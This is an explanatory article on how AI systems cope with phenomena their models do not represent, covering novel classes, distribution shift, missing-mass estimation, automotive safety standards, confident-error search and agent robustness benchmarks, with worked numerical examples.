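# Robustness to unmodelled phenomena in AI

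## What an unmodelled phenomenon is

Every AI system works from a model of part of the world: the categories it can assign, the variables it measures, and the rules that connect them. Designers write some of this model by hand, and training derives the rest from data. An unmodelled phenomenon is anything that affects the system's results but that its model cannot represent. Robustness to such phenomena means that the system still works when one occurs, or at least fails without doing much damage.

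A modest example comes from stream ecology. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs an annual survey of freshwater streams, in which collectors gather stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies with a kicknet. Experts then identify each insect in the laboratory, at least to genus, because the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. The work is slow, so a group at Oregon State University trained a computer vision system to do it from photographs. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher in the group, used the system as a cautionary tale in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017).

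The training photographs covered 54 taxonomic groups. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a later talk on the same questions, reports about 100 specimens per group and an accuracy of about 90%. The researchers then considered running the classifier on real kicknet samples, which also contain leaves, twigs, worms and insects of other species (some 76,000 species of freshwater insects exist worldwide). They had trained the classifier discriminatively, meaning that it learned only the boundaries between the 54 groups. These boundaries divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so every image falls into one of them. The classifier would therefore label a twig as some kind of stonefly, caddisfly or mayfly and count it.

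One remedy is a rule that rejects any image the classifier assigns with low confidence, which can catch foreign objects that fall near the boundaries between classes. The rule's false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that it rejects, here insects from the 54 groups. Its missed-alarm rate is the share of novel cases that it lets through. A stricter rule lowers the missed-alarm rate but raises the false-alarm rate, and the equal error rate is the value at which the two match. Dietterich put it at more than 20% for the insect classifier (20% in the 2024 talk) and called this unacceptably high. At 20%, if a sample contained 800 insects from the 54 groups and 200 other objects, the rule would discard 160 of the insects and count 40 of the other objects.

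Newer models still face the forced choice. Vision-language models, which match images with text, train on data from across the internet. But *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark built around possibly undescribed insects, notes that they keep a closed-set bias because they choose among a limited set of queries.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and four nested spaces

A known unknown, in Dietterich's usage, is an uncertainty that the system's model represents explicitly. Since the 1980s the standard way to handle one has been to list the variables whose values are uncertain, define a joint probability distribution over them, and update it on what the system observes. For example, the insect classifier represents a known unknown when it gives a blurred photograph a 60% chance of showing one genus and a 40% chance of showing another. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that the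 model does not represent at all, such as a twig. The term describes the limits of the model, and its designers may know about the things it leaves out, as the Oregon State researchers knew about twigs.

Other authors use the words differently, which causes confusion. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) uses "known unknowns" for randomness in the world and "unknown unknowns" for any uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, including the kind that a Bayesian model represents. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) define "unknown unknowns" by what people can anticipate. They build on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Milton Friedman rejected this distinction because he thought we may treat people as if they put a probability on every conceivable event.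 His argument covers only conceivable events, and nobody could have put a probability on the invention of the wheel without already having the idea of a wheel. Whether something is conceivable is easier to settle for a machine than for a person, because one can inspect the machine's list of labels and variables and see whether the twig is on it.

In the 2024 talk, Dietterich drew four nested spaces. The innermost is the task, which is the range of problems the system must handle. Next is the modelled universe, which contains whatever the system's categories and features can represent. The known universe contains everything the designer knows about, and the outermost space is the possible universe, which is presumably unbounded. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is no larger than the task, because supervised training only produces features good enough to tell the known classes apart.

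Twigs are in the known universe but not the modelled one, and a few hundred photographs would be enough to add them to it. An insect that no entomologist has described is outside the known universe, and careful data collection alone does not produce a labelled photograph of it. Insects provide many examples of both. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 86% of land species remain undescribed, and adds that only 65% of the more than two million species in the Catalogue of Life have any record in the main international database of sightings.

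Larger models would solve only part of this problem, according to Dietterich. He says that foundation models, the very large networks trained on broad collections of data, have a modelled universe nearly identical to the known one, although what they have learned may be unreliable. Their modelled universe still does not cover the possible universe. For example, a Onewheel, a single-wheeled electric skateboard, would be novel to such a model on the day it first appeared on the road. The hope is that the model's features would be rich enough to distinguish the Onewheel from every familiar object.

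### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives two reasons. The first is that nobody can list everything relevant to an action. AI researchers long ago split this difficulty into the qualification problem (an action has endless preconditions) and the ramification problem (it has endless consequences). For example, the preconditions for starting a car include fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe.

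His second reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could write it. He summarises learning theory, roughly, as

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ training data size.

Under this rule of thumb, a model ten times as complex needs ten times the data to reach the same error rate, and a model of everything would need an impossible amount. The rule has become less of a practical obstacle since 2017, as his own remarks on foundation models imply, because the data grew along with the models. The qualification problem has not weakened in the same way, because no data set, however large, contains evidence of a precondition that has always held.

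### Five kinds of unmodelled phenomenon

What exactly the model lacks decides which remedy can work, so it pays to be specific. Five kinds cover most cases.

A novel class is a kind of thing that occurs in use but had no label in training. Dietterich gives the example of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A classifier built before the disease existed could only assign such an image to an older category. Novel things can look like familiar ones. *CUBE* (2026) points out that insects from unknown species often share wing shapes, textures and colours with known local species. Lehman and colleagues imagine a mushroom of an unknown variety whose cap size and thickness place it among the varieties seen in training. A trained network will still classify it as edible or deadly, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone.

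An input range is unfamiliar when the model includes the category but the examples look unlike those in the training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) mentions stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel.

The potato in the tail pipe is an example of a missing variable. A model that uses fuel and battery charge to predict whether a car will start may be right for years, but it cannot account for a blocked exhaust.

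An unmodelled phenomenon can also be a change in a mechanism, the process by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes. For example, the angle of the steering wheel and the state of the tyres determine a car's path. After a flat tyre or a loss of power steering, two of Dietterich's examples, the same steering command produces a different turn.

The fifth kind, the novel hazard, concerns harm more than prediction. Dietterich defines a hazard as a region of the state space that is likely to lead to harm. Safety engineers fix an operating domain (the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work), list the hazards they know of, put a margin around each, and optimise the controller within those margins, so a hazard missing from the list gets no margin. The 2010 Flash Crash is an example. Automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations and created a feedback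 loop that, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

### The same kinds as distribution shift

Much of the technical literature uses the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is the input and y is the correct output, their joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each output is for a given input. Learning theory gives guarantees only when this joint distribution is the same in training and in use. The two distributions can differ in P(x), in P(y|x), or in the set of values that y can take.

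When P(x) alone changes, researchers speak of covariate shift, and several methods adapt a model to it on the assumption that P(y|x) has stayed put. The arrival of new labels goes by the name of semantic shift. A missing variable is less straightforward. Call it z. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z|x), summed over the values of z,

so the conditional that a model learns is an average over whatever values of z were common during training. Say that a car with fuel and a charged battery starts 99 times in 100 if the exhaust is clear and never if something blocks it. With one exhaust in a thousand blocked, the model learns a starting probability of 98.9%. Park the car in a street where pranksters have blocked half of the exhausts, and the true figure is 49.5%. No mechanism has changed and the inputs look the same as ever, yet P(y|x) has moved.

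| Kind | What changes | Do the inputs alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novel class | The set of labels, and usually P(x) | Sometimes |
| Unfamiliar input range | P(x) | Usually |
| Missing variable | P(y given x), when the frequency of the hidden variable changes | Rarely |
| Changed mechanism | P(y given x) | Often not; outcomes do |
| Novel hazard | Possibly nothing until the harm begins | Not reliably |

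Distribution shift describes four of the five kinds well, but only partly describes the fifth, in the last row. For example, a trading program can receive ordinary prices until its own orders, together with those of other programs, start to drive them.

### When every candidate model is wrong

Statisticians call a problem M-closed when one of the candidate models is true but the analyst does not know which, and M-open when none of them is true. The danger is that the usual probability calculations can be done just as easily in either case. Lehman and colleagues observe that a Bayesian method needs a defined space of hypotheses before it can calculate uncertainty across them.

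Suppose an analyst considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood of the first hypothesis exceeds that of the second by a factor of (0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰ ÷ (0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰, or about 794, so the analyst gives the first a probability of 99.9% even though it is false. More tosses will push that figure closer to 100%, because the calculation divides all the probability between the two hypotheses and leaves none for the possibility that both are wrong. A classifier that divides all its probability among 54 groups has the same defect when shown a picture of a twig, which belongs to none of them.

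Two families of methods protect against errors in a model's parameters or probabilities, but not against phenomena the model leaves out. Robust optimisation seeks the decision x that maximises the minimum of J(x; δ), where J is the objective and an imagined adversary picks the perturbations δ to the model's parameters, each within a stated range and all together within a budget B. Risk-averse objectives give up some average reward to improve the bad outcomes. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, a policy chosen to maximise it for the worst tenth raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up much of the upside. He also reports a proof by Chow and colleagues that such a policy is the best reply to an adversary who may multiply the model's transition probabilities, so long as the product of the multipliers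 along any path stays below 1/α, which is ten for the worst tenth. This protects against probabilities that are somewhat off. But multiplying zero still gives zero, so an event to which the model gives no probability, or for which it has no symbol, stays impossible whatever the adversary does. Robust optimisation has the same limit, since its adversary can loosen or tighten the constraints already in the model but cannot add one that nobody thought of. Lehman and colleagues argue that hard optimisation inside the stated range can even make a system more brittle outside it. They point to the subprime crisis of 2007, which came at least in part from optimising against a model in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated.

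### Measuring detection

If a model cannot represent a twig, a second mechanism may still detect that something is unfamiliar. Most such mechanisms compute an anomaly score, which is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm and missed-alarm rates both depend on the threshold. To compare anomaly scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random novel case gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

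Suppose three ordinary cases score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two novel cases score 0.3 and 0.5. The novel case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one novel and one ordinary case, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.25 detects both novel cases but raises a false alarm on one of the three ordinary ones. Raising the threshold to 0.45 removes the false alarm but misses one of the novel cases.

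Chen and colleagues used this measure to test 38 methods on photographs of moths from three regions. The best method exceeded 85% in every region, but results depended on where the unfamiliar moths came from. For northeastern North America, the top result was 95.1% on moths from Australia and 87.4% on unfamiliar moths from the surrounding area, which tend to be more closely related to the known ones. When the insect was masked out of the picture, one of the better methods dropped to 46.6%, about chance, so the background alone did not reveal which moths were unfamiliar. Most of the "unknown" species were already known to science, and the researchers had withheld them from training. The methods that did well on the benchmark also tended to do well on 197 photographs from an island in Panama, many of which showed species that are probably new to science.

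These figures can be roughly compared with the stream insect results if the scores of ordinary and novel cases follow bell curves of equal width. An equal error rate of 20% then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, so nearby moths in 2025 were about as hard to reject as twigs and worms had been for the Oregon State classifier. The newer task is much harder, though, because the North American set has 2,497 look-alike species, compared with 54 groups of stream insects. *CUBE* has since claimed a new best result on the Central American moths, using extra species in training. The benchmark also omits one kind of unmodelled phenomenon, poor image quality. It contains only high-resolution images, but the camera traps that would use these methods often produce poorer ones.

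### Four strategies

Dietterich collected four ideas for coping with what a model leaves out, and expected that there were others. One is to detect that the model is failing before the system acts on it, by screening individual inputs or watching for changes in the data stream. Another is to use causal models, which describe cause and effect and so transfer to new conditions better than correlations do, as long as the causal variables stay the same. A third is to give the system a portfolio of different models or algorithms for the same task, so that if one fails, it can use another. The fourth is to expand the model to cover some of what it left out, though each addition may introduce an error that inference then spreads.

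## Estimating what a model leaves out before it is used

All four strategies take time and money, and developers can plan them better with some idea of how much the model leaves out. They can start estimating this well before release, usually by writing a list of conditions and hazards. They then use statistics to estimate roughly how much the list is missing, and tests on labelled data to look for particular gaps.

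### The operating domain and the known hazards

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in June 2022, gives carmakers a written procedure for the first part of this work. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle in front and brakes on a highway. The system's poor recognition is a "functional insufficiency", and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the "triggering condition" that exposes it. The specification can also be inadequate, for instance when it omits an uncommon road sign.

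The estimate starts with the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed for. Under the standard, these are whatever conditions the specification states, so the domain is only as precise as the specification. They can include place, time and surroundings, or properties of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and the range of its sensors. For the insect classifier, the specification might list the streams, the season, the camera and the 54 groups, and it would have to state whether a sample may contain twigs.

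Developers then list the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which they can derive from traffic statistics. They look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how likely the resulting hazards are. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), they test the system further if the risk meets the criterion and modify it if not. A modification can be a better sensor, a restriction on where the function works, or a handover to the driver.

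ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. A twig would count as known, even though the insect classifier cannot represent it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to prove by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a team can add a thousand scenarios to its catalogue and hardly change the risk if cars almost never meet them.

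The developer still has to argue how low the remaining risk must be. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk but does not supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard never explicitly defines "hazardous event", a term its risk model relies on, so two teams could count different events as hazardous.

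Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when events are dependent. Suppose streets fill with children after dark on 1% of evenings, and costumes that confuse a pedestrian detector appear on one evening in 365. Multiplying the two suggests that they coincide on one evening in 36,500. But both happen on Halloween, so the true figure is one in 365. The standard therefore tells developers to allow for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions.

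### How much is still unseen

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind never yet observed. It sounds impossible to estimate, because nobody has any data on the unseen kinds. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way during the Second World War, while they were trying to break the Enigma cipher, as Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, recounts. Their estimate is

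missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a delivery robot has logged 2,000 unusual events, and 60 kinds of event appear once each. The estimate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%, so about 30 of the next 1,000 unusual events should be of a kind that is not in the log.

This works because an event removed from the log at random is a fair substitute for the next one, and the chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the log is 60 in 2,000. Algebraically, a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. The estimate is therefore one observation behind, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the resulting bias shrinks as 1/n.

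A related tool, the rule of three, bounds the probability of a particular event that has not occurred in any trial. If the event has probability θ per trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of θ ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n, or about 3/n. If none of the robot's 2,000 events was a collision, the upper bound on the probability of a collision is about 0.15% per event.

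The bound falls slowly, so ruling out rare disasters takes a lot of testing. To support a claim that a critical mishap occurs at most once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times the interval between mishaps. Ten times would be a billion miles here, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

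The rule also assumes that someone picked the event in advance. Painsky describes a New Zealand health report that sorted cancers into 75 types and recorded 58 new cases among Maori women under 30. Only 37 of the types occurred. For any one of the missing 38, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.2% of cases. A bound that holds for all of them at once is −ln(0.05/k) ÷ n, where k is the number of types, which gives 12.6%. This bound grows with k, which is a problem when nobody knows how many types exist. Painsky derives a bound from the worst possible distribution over any number of types, and for 58 cases it is about 8.9%.

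All these figures depend on the observations being independent and coming from the same distribution as future cases. Repeated observations of the same event are not independent. If two cameras log each of the robot's events separately, every kind appears at least twice, so f₁ and the estimate of what is missing both drop to zero. A team should therefore count separate encounters rather than video frames.

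A bound estimated from past data can become useless when the world changes. For example, a log from a city without electric scooters supports a tight bound on scooter collisions, but only until a scooter rental company arrives. The same limit applies in software testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes the Good–Turing estimate for the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the security assessor missed, but only if the attacker's resources and tools are no better than the assessor's.

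The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to thinly observed states by measuring the share of use that falls in states with fewer than τ training examples. In data from body-worn sensors, the states were first defined as 14 activities. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the definition raised the number of states to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass, although the data were the same.

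With still finer divisions, they report about 95% at τ = 5, and about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as a sign of a general property of machine learning, but a simpler explanation is that dividing any small data set finely enough gives a high figure. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, so the figures omit the probability of unseen states that Good–Turing estimates.

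### When surprises come from very many rare kinds

The usual way to improve a vehicle is to drive it, see what goes wrong, and fix that. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues that this can fail even after enormous amounts of testing. He compares two imaginary worlds in which an unsafe surprise occurs once every million miles. There are 100 kinds of surprise in one world and 100,000 in the other. The Good–Turing rows in this table follow from his numbers.

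| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

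In the world with 100,000 kinds, the team finds and fixes about a thousand separate problems, and the car is 1% better. The surprise rate before the fixes is the same in both worlds, so the team has to use the log to work out which world it is in. If most of the surprises in the log are the only ones of their kind, more driving and fixing will achieve little.

It is unclear whether real roads resemble the second world, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind. If each removed ten, the thousand fixes would raise the interval to about 1.11 million miles, which is still poor. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help.

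More recent experience has given Koopman further reasons for doubt. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that familiar things can combine in surprising ways. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign's pole and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person, a stop sign and a pole, but a car should move off after stopping in the first case and stay put in the second. Such combinations make the number of kinds of surprise practically endless. Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses.

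### Searching for confident errors

Many rare failures can share one cause, so finding one can help testers find others. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. A tester who finds one such failure should test the system on more people in yellow.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm. The paper uses "unknown unknowns" for errors a model makes with high confidence, whatever the cause, so "confident errors" is a clearer name. The method needs only the model's outputs, a pool of unlabelled cases and a person who can supply correct labels for some of them. The user picks a critical class for which false positives are harmful, and the method searches the cases the model assigned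 to that class with confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments.

The algorithm first divides these cases into partitions. It uses a standard program for finding frequent patterns to generate candidate descriptions, such as "contains feature A and lacks feature B". It scores each description on how similar the matching cases are in their features and confidence, how different they are from the rest, and how short the description is. It then repeatedly picks the description that adds the most new cases relative to its score, until every case belongs to a partition.

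A bandit algorithm then decides which partition to sample next. Such algorithms take their name from slot machines, and they divide a limited number of tries among options whose payoffs are unknown. This one draws a case from every partition once. After that, it picks the partition i with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln N ÷ Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of labels spent on the partition so far and N is the total for all partitions, with older labels counting for less. The added term favours partitions that the search has neglected. A label pays 1 if it reveals an error and 0 otherwise, minus 0.2 times the cost of getting it, so at full cost an error is worth 0.8 and a correct prediction −0.2.

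Older labels count for less because the search uses up the cases in a partition. If a partition had 80 cases left when a label came in and has 40 left now, that label has half its original weight.

The researchers tested the method on four data sets, with a budget equal to 20% of the cases being searched. One set had 25,000 images of cats and dogs, and the training half contained only black dogs and cats that were not black. A model can separate these by colour alone, but it then misclassifies a white dog as a cat. Two sets of 10,000 sentences from film reviews had whole subgroups missing from the training data. For the fourth, they trained models on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books.

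Confident errors were clustered. Entropy, which is lower when errors are concentrated in fewer partitions, was 32–37% below that of a random division into partitions of the same sizes. The bandit algorithm had the smallest shortfall from an ideal search on three of the four data sets, and another method did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the images, the full method also did better than random sampling, than picking the cases where the model was least confident, and than two ways of picking the cases furthest from the training data. It used few labels on white cats, which were in the training data, and many on brown dogs and white chihuahuas until no chihuahuas were left.

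These conditions favoured the method, which assumes that errors come in coherent groups, because the researchers had created three of the four gaps by removing such groups. The method also assumes that the recorded features can tell the groups apart. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if they cannot, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. The results rank the search methods but do not give the share of confident errors that each one missed. Any search is also limited to the pool of unlabelled images, so it cannot find a white dog if the pool does not contain one.

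### Withholding whole groups

A developer can also create a gap on purpose with a held-out-group test. The developer removes one whole group, such as a class, site or month, from the training data, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the missing group, then repeats this for each group in turn. The usual test instead splits the data at random, so every class, site and month appears in both the training and test data.

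The choice of group determines what the test can reveal. Withholding a class of insect shows how often the classifier gives a confident label to a kind of insect it wasn't trained on. If the developer started from a network trained on internet images, however, those images may have included the class, and the result will look too good. Withholding a hospital shows whether the model relies on one scanner or one kind of patient. Training on earlier years and testing on the latest shows how much accuracy drops as conditions change.

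Suppose a model for reading X-rays scores 92% on a random split of data from five hospitals. When the developer trains it on four hospitals and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each hospital, it scores 90%, 88%, 91%, 71% and 89%. The 71% matters more than the average of about 86%, because it shows that something about the fourth hospital is missing from the other four. The developer can then find out what it is.

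A good result is harder to interpret, because the number of hospitals matters more than the number of X-rays. Suppose the model had done well at all five. The calculation behind the rule of three sets (1 − θ)⁵ = 0.05, where θ is the share of hospitals at which the model fails, so θ could still be as high as 45%. (The shortcut 3/n is too crude for such a small n.) This bound also assumes that future hospitals resemble the five, and the tests will not include a disease that none of the five has encountered.

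The split must also keep related cases on the same side. Pal and colleagues cut their public sensor recordings from two people into five-second windows starting every two and a half seconds. Neighbouring windows therefore share half their data, and an ordinary 70/30 split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Training on one person and testing on the other would be harder and more informative.

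### Comparing simulated data with real data

Another check needs no withheld group. An analyst fits a model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and asks whether the real one would look out of place among them. For a Bayesian model, this is called a posterior predictive check. To simulate each data set, the analyst draws parameters θ from the posterior distribution p(θ|y), where y is the real data, and generates new data from the model with those parameters. The analyst then compares a chosen summary T of the simulated data with the same summary of the real data. If T is almost always larger, or almost always smaller, in the simulations than in the real data, the model has left something out.

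In the previous section's example, a fair coin landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the analyst became 99.9% sure that it lands heads 40% of the time. Data sets simulated from that posterior contain 50 or more heads only about 3% of the time, so the check casts doubt on the model, which the posterior alone cannot do. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the analyst is even more certain of the 40% figure, but the real count is now more than six standard deviations above the simulated average.

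Whether the check detects an omission depends on the choice of T. Suppose a log records 10,000 attempts to start a car, 100 on each of 100 streets, with the failure rates used earlier: 1% with a clear exhaust and 100% with a blocked one. Ten exhausts were blocked, all on the same street, and the model does not include exhausts. Fitted to the log, it estimates an overall failure rate of 1.1% and predicts about 110 failures, which matches the log, so a check on the total finds nothing wrong. A check on the street with the most failures finds the discrepancy, because that street usually has four or five failures in logs simulated from the model and about eleven in the real one. The analyst can then tell which street to investigate, but not that the cause is potatoes in the exhausts.

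Many classifiers that cannot generate images can still be checked using the labels they generate. If a classifier gives its label for each of 400 photographs a 90% chance of being correct, about 360 labels should be right, with a standard deviation of 6 if the errors are independent. If only 331 were right, that would clearly indicate a problem, and checking each stream or camera separately may show where it comes from.

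Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. The model is fitted and tested on the same data, so it agrees with the data more closely than it should. The check also covers only conditions that occurred during data collection. If none of the exhausts in the log had been blocked, the real and simulated logs would have matched on every street.

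## Expanding the model

The obvious remedy for a known gap is to add the missing part, for example by giving the insect classifier a 55th label for twigs and retraining it. But there are far too many known things to add one at a time, and developers can't collect examples of things nobody has thought of. Researchers have looked for ways to add knowledge in bulk, or to let a system add it during use. Dietterich argued in 2017 that AI systems failed mainly because they modelled almost nothing, so even a partial expansion could help a lot.

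| Way of expanding | What it adds | Main cost | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Facts and rules | Expert labour, or errors from automatic extraction | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Broad training data | Features for most familiar things | Computing power, and knowledge that is hard to check | Things newer than the data |
| Simulation | Rare cases and unusual combinations | Building the simulator and checking its realism | Mechanisms the simulator lacks |
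| Growing model | New clusters, during use | Unnecessary clusters, which need merging | Features the designers did not include |
| Model repair | Corrected values, during use | A hand-written model and a search through possible changes | Quantities missing from the model |

### Knowledge written by hand or extracted from the web

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His team encoded everyday facts and rules in a logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Dietterich credits the project with some interesting applications and insights, and notes that a company called Lucid licensed it. Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023, but it never became the general foundation for AI that he hoped to build.

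Extracting facts from text automatically takes less human work than entering them by hand. NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), which Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, read web pages continuously and added what it found to a knowledge base. That year the *New York Times* reported a mistake that began when NELL classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. Because it had processed a sentence about deleting Internet cookies, it inferred from a later sentence about deleting files that files were probably baked goods too. The project's leader, Tom Mitchell, had to correct the first error by hand to stop the rest.

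Dietterich warned that errors can spread through an expanded model, and this risk grows with the length of the inference. Suppose each fact in a knowledge base has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all the facts behind a conclusion are correct is then 82% (0.98¹⁰) if it needs ten facts, and only 36% if it needs fifty. An expanded model can therefore be less accurate than the original, and Dietterich recommended continual testing to catch this.

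Web search companies are in a good position to do such testing. Google, Microsoft and others use large knowledge bases of objects and relationships, and Dietterich pointed out that millions of queries a day expose the errors in them. Facts about rare hazards matter for robustness to unusual events, but they get much less of this scrutiny because hardly anyone relies on them until the hazard occurs.

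Language models now do much of the work that Lenat and Mitchell had in mind. They learn everyday knowledge from text, so nobody has to write it in logic, but their developers have no list of facts to inspect and correct.

### Very broad training data

In his 2024 talk, Dietterich described training on all the data one can find instead of on a narrow set of classes. Developers then add artificial variation, such as rotated images, simulated snow and pixel noise, along with synthetic examples. To do well on such varied material, a network needs features for most of the things people photograph and write about. Dietterich therefore places the modelled universe of a large pretrained model close to the known universe.

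His suggestions for future research indicate why he considers these models' knowledge unreliable. He wants ways to verify that a model behaves smoothly between its training examples, that its uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the relationships it has learned are causal. Training on more data does not guarantee any of these. For example, a model might recognise a Onewheel in every photograph and still badly misjudge how quickly one can stop.

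One way to test the value of breadth is to give a model tasks it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, places agents in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

A high score on such a benchmark would suggest that a pretrained model can handle more than what was in its training data. But it would not show that the model will cope with a surprise in ordinary use. The designers built the environments for people to solve, so they already understood everything in them, and mistakes in a game hurt nobody. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 also starts without a strategy, whereas in practice an unmodelled phenomenon often appears during familiar work, when an agent already has a strategy that used to succeed.

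Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this situation using tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They had GPT-5.5 attempt each task several times, list the assumptions its successful attempts relied on, such as that a certain folder was writable, and then alter the environment to make one of those assumptions false. The instructions and the goal stayed the same. They kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

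They tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts per task. The average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones in the first set, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks (94.5% to 89.4%) but lower on the altered ones (61.9% to 74.2%).

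More computation at the time of use helped some models. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the seven on the original tasks, dropped from 97.0% to 74.5% on the first set, although the selection of tasks favoured it. The assumption that a folder is writable is very ordinary. Models trained on much of the internet have plenty of information about read-only folders, but the weaker agents lacked the ability to use it when their plan stopped working.

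### Simulated rare cases

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or too dangerous to collect. The simplest method, domain randomisation, starts with a list of the simulator's settings, such as the friction of the road, the weight of the load and the position of the sun. The developer chooses a range for each setting, and the simulator draws new values at random for every training episode. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

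average of J(π; ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where ξ is the full list of settings, p(ξ) is the distribution the developer chose, and J is how well the policy does under those settings. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should look like one more draw. Robust optimisation, by contrast, maximises the worst case within a range.

The choice of range matters. A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a road with friction coefficient μ needs 10² ÷ (2 × 9.8 × μ) metres to stop. If the simulator draws μ between 0.3 and 0.9, the stopping distance varies from about 6 to 17 metres, and a policy can pass every training episode by braking 17 metres before an obstacle. On ice with a μ of 0.1, the car needs 51 metres, so this policy would brake too late. Widening the range to include ice would fix this, but the car would then brake earlier on dry roads too, unless it can tell from its sensors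 how slippery the road is.

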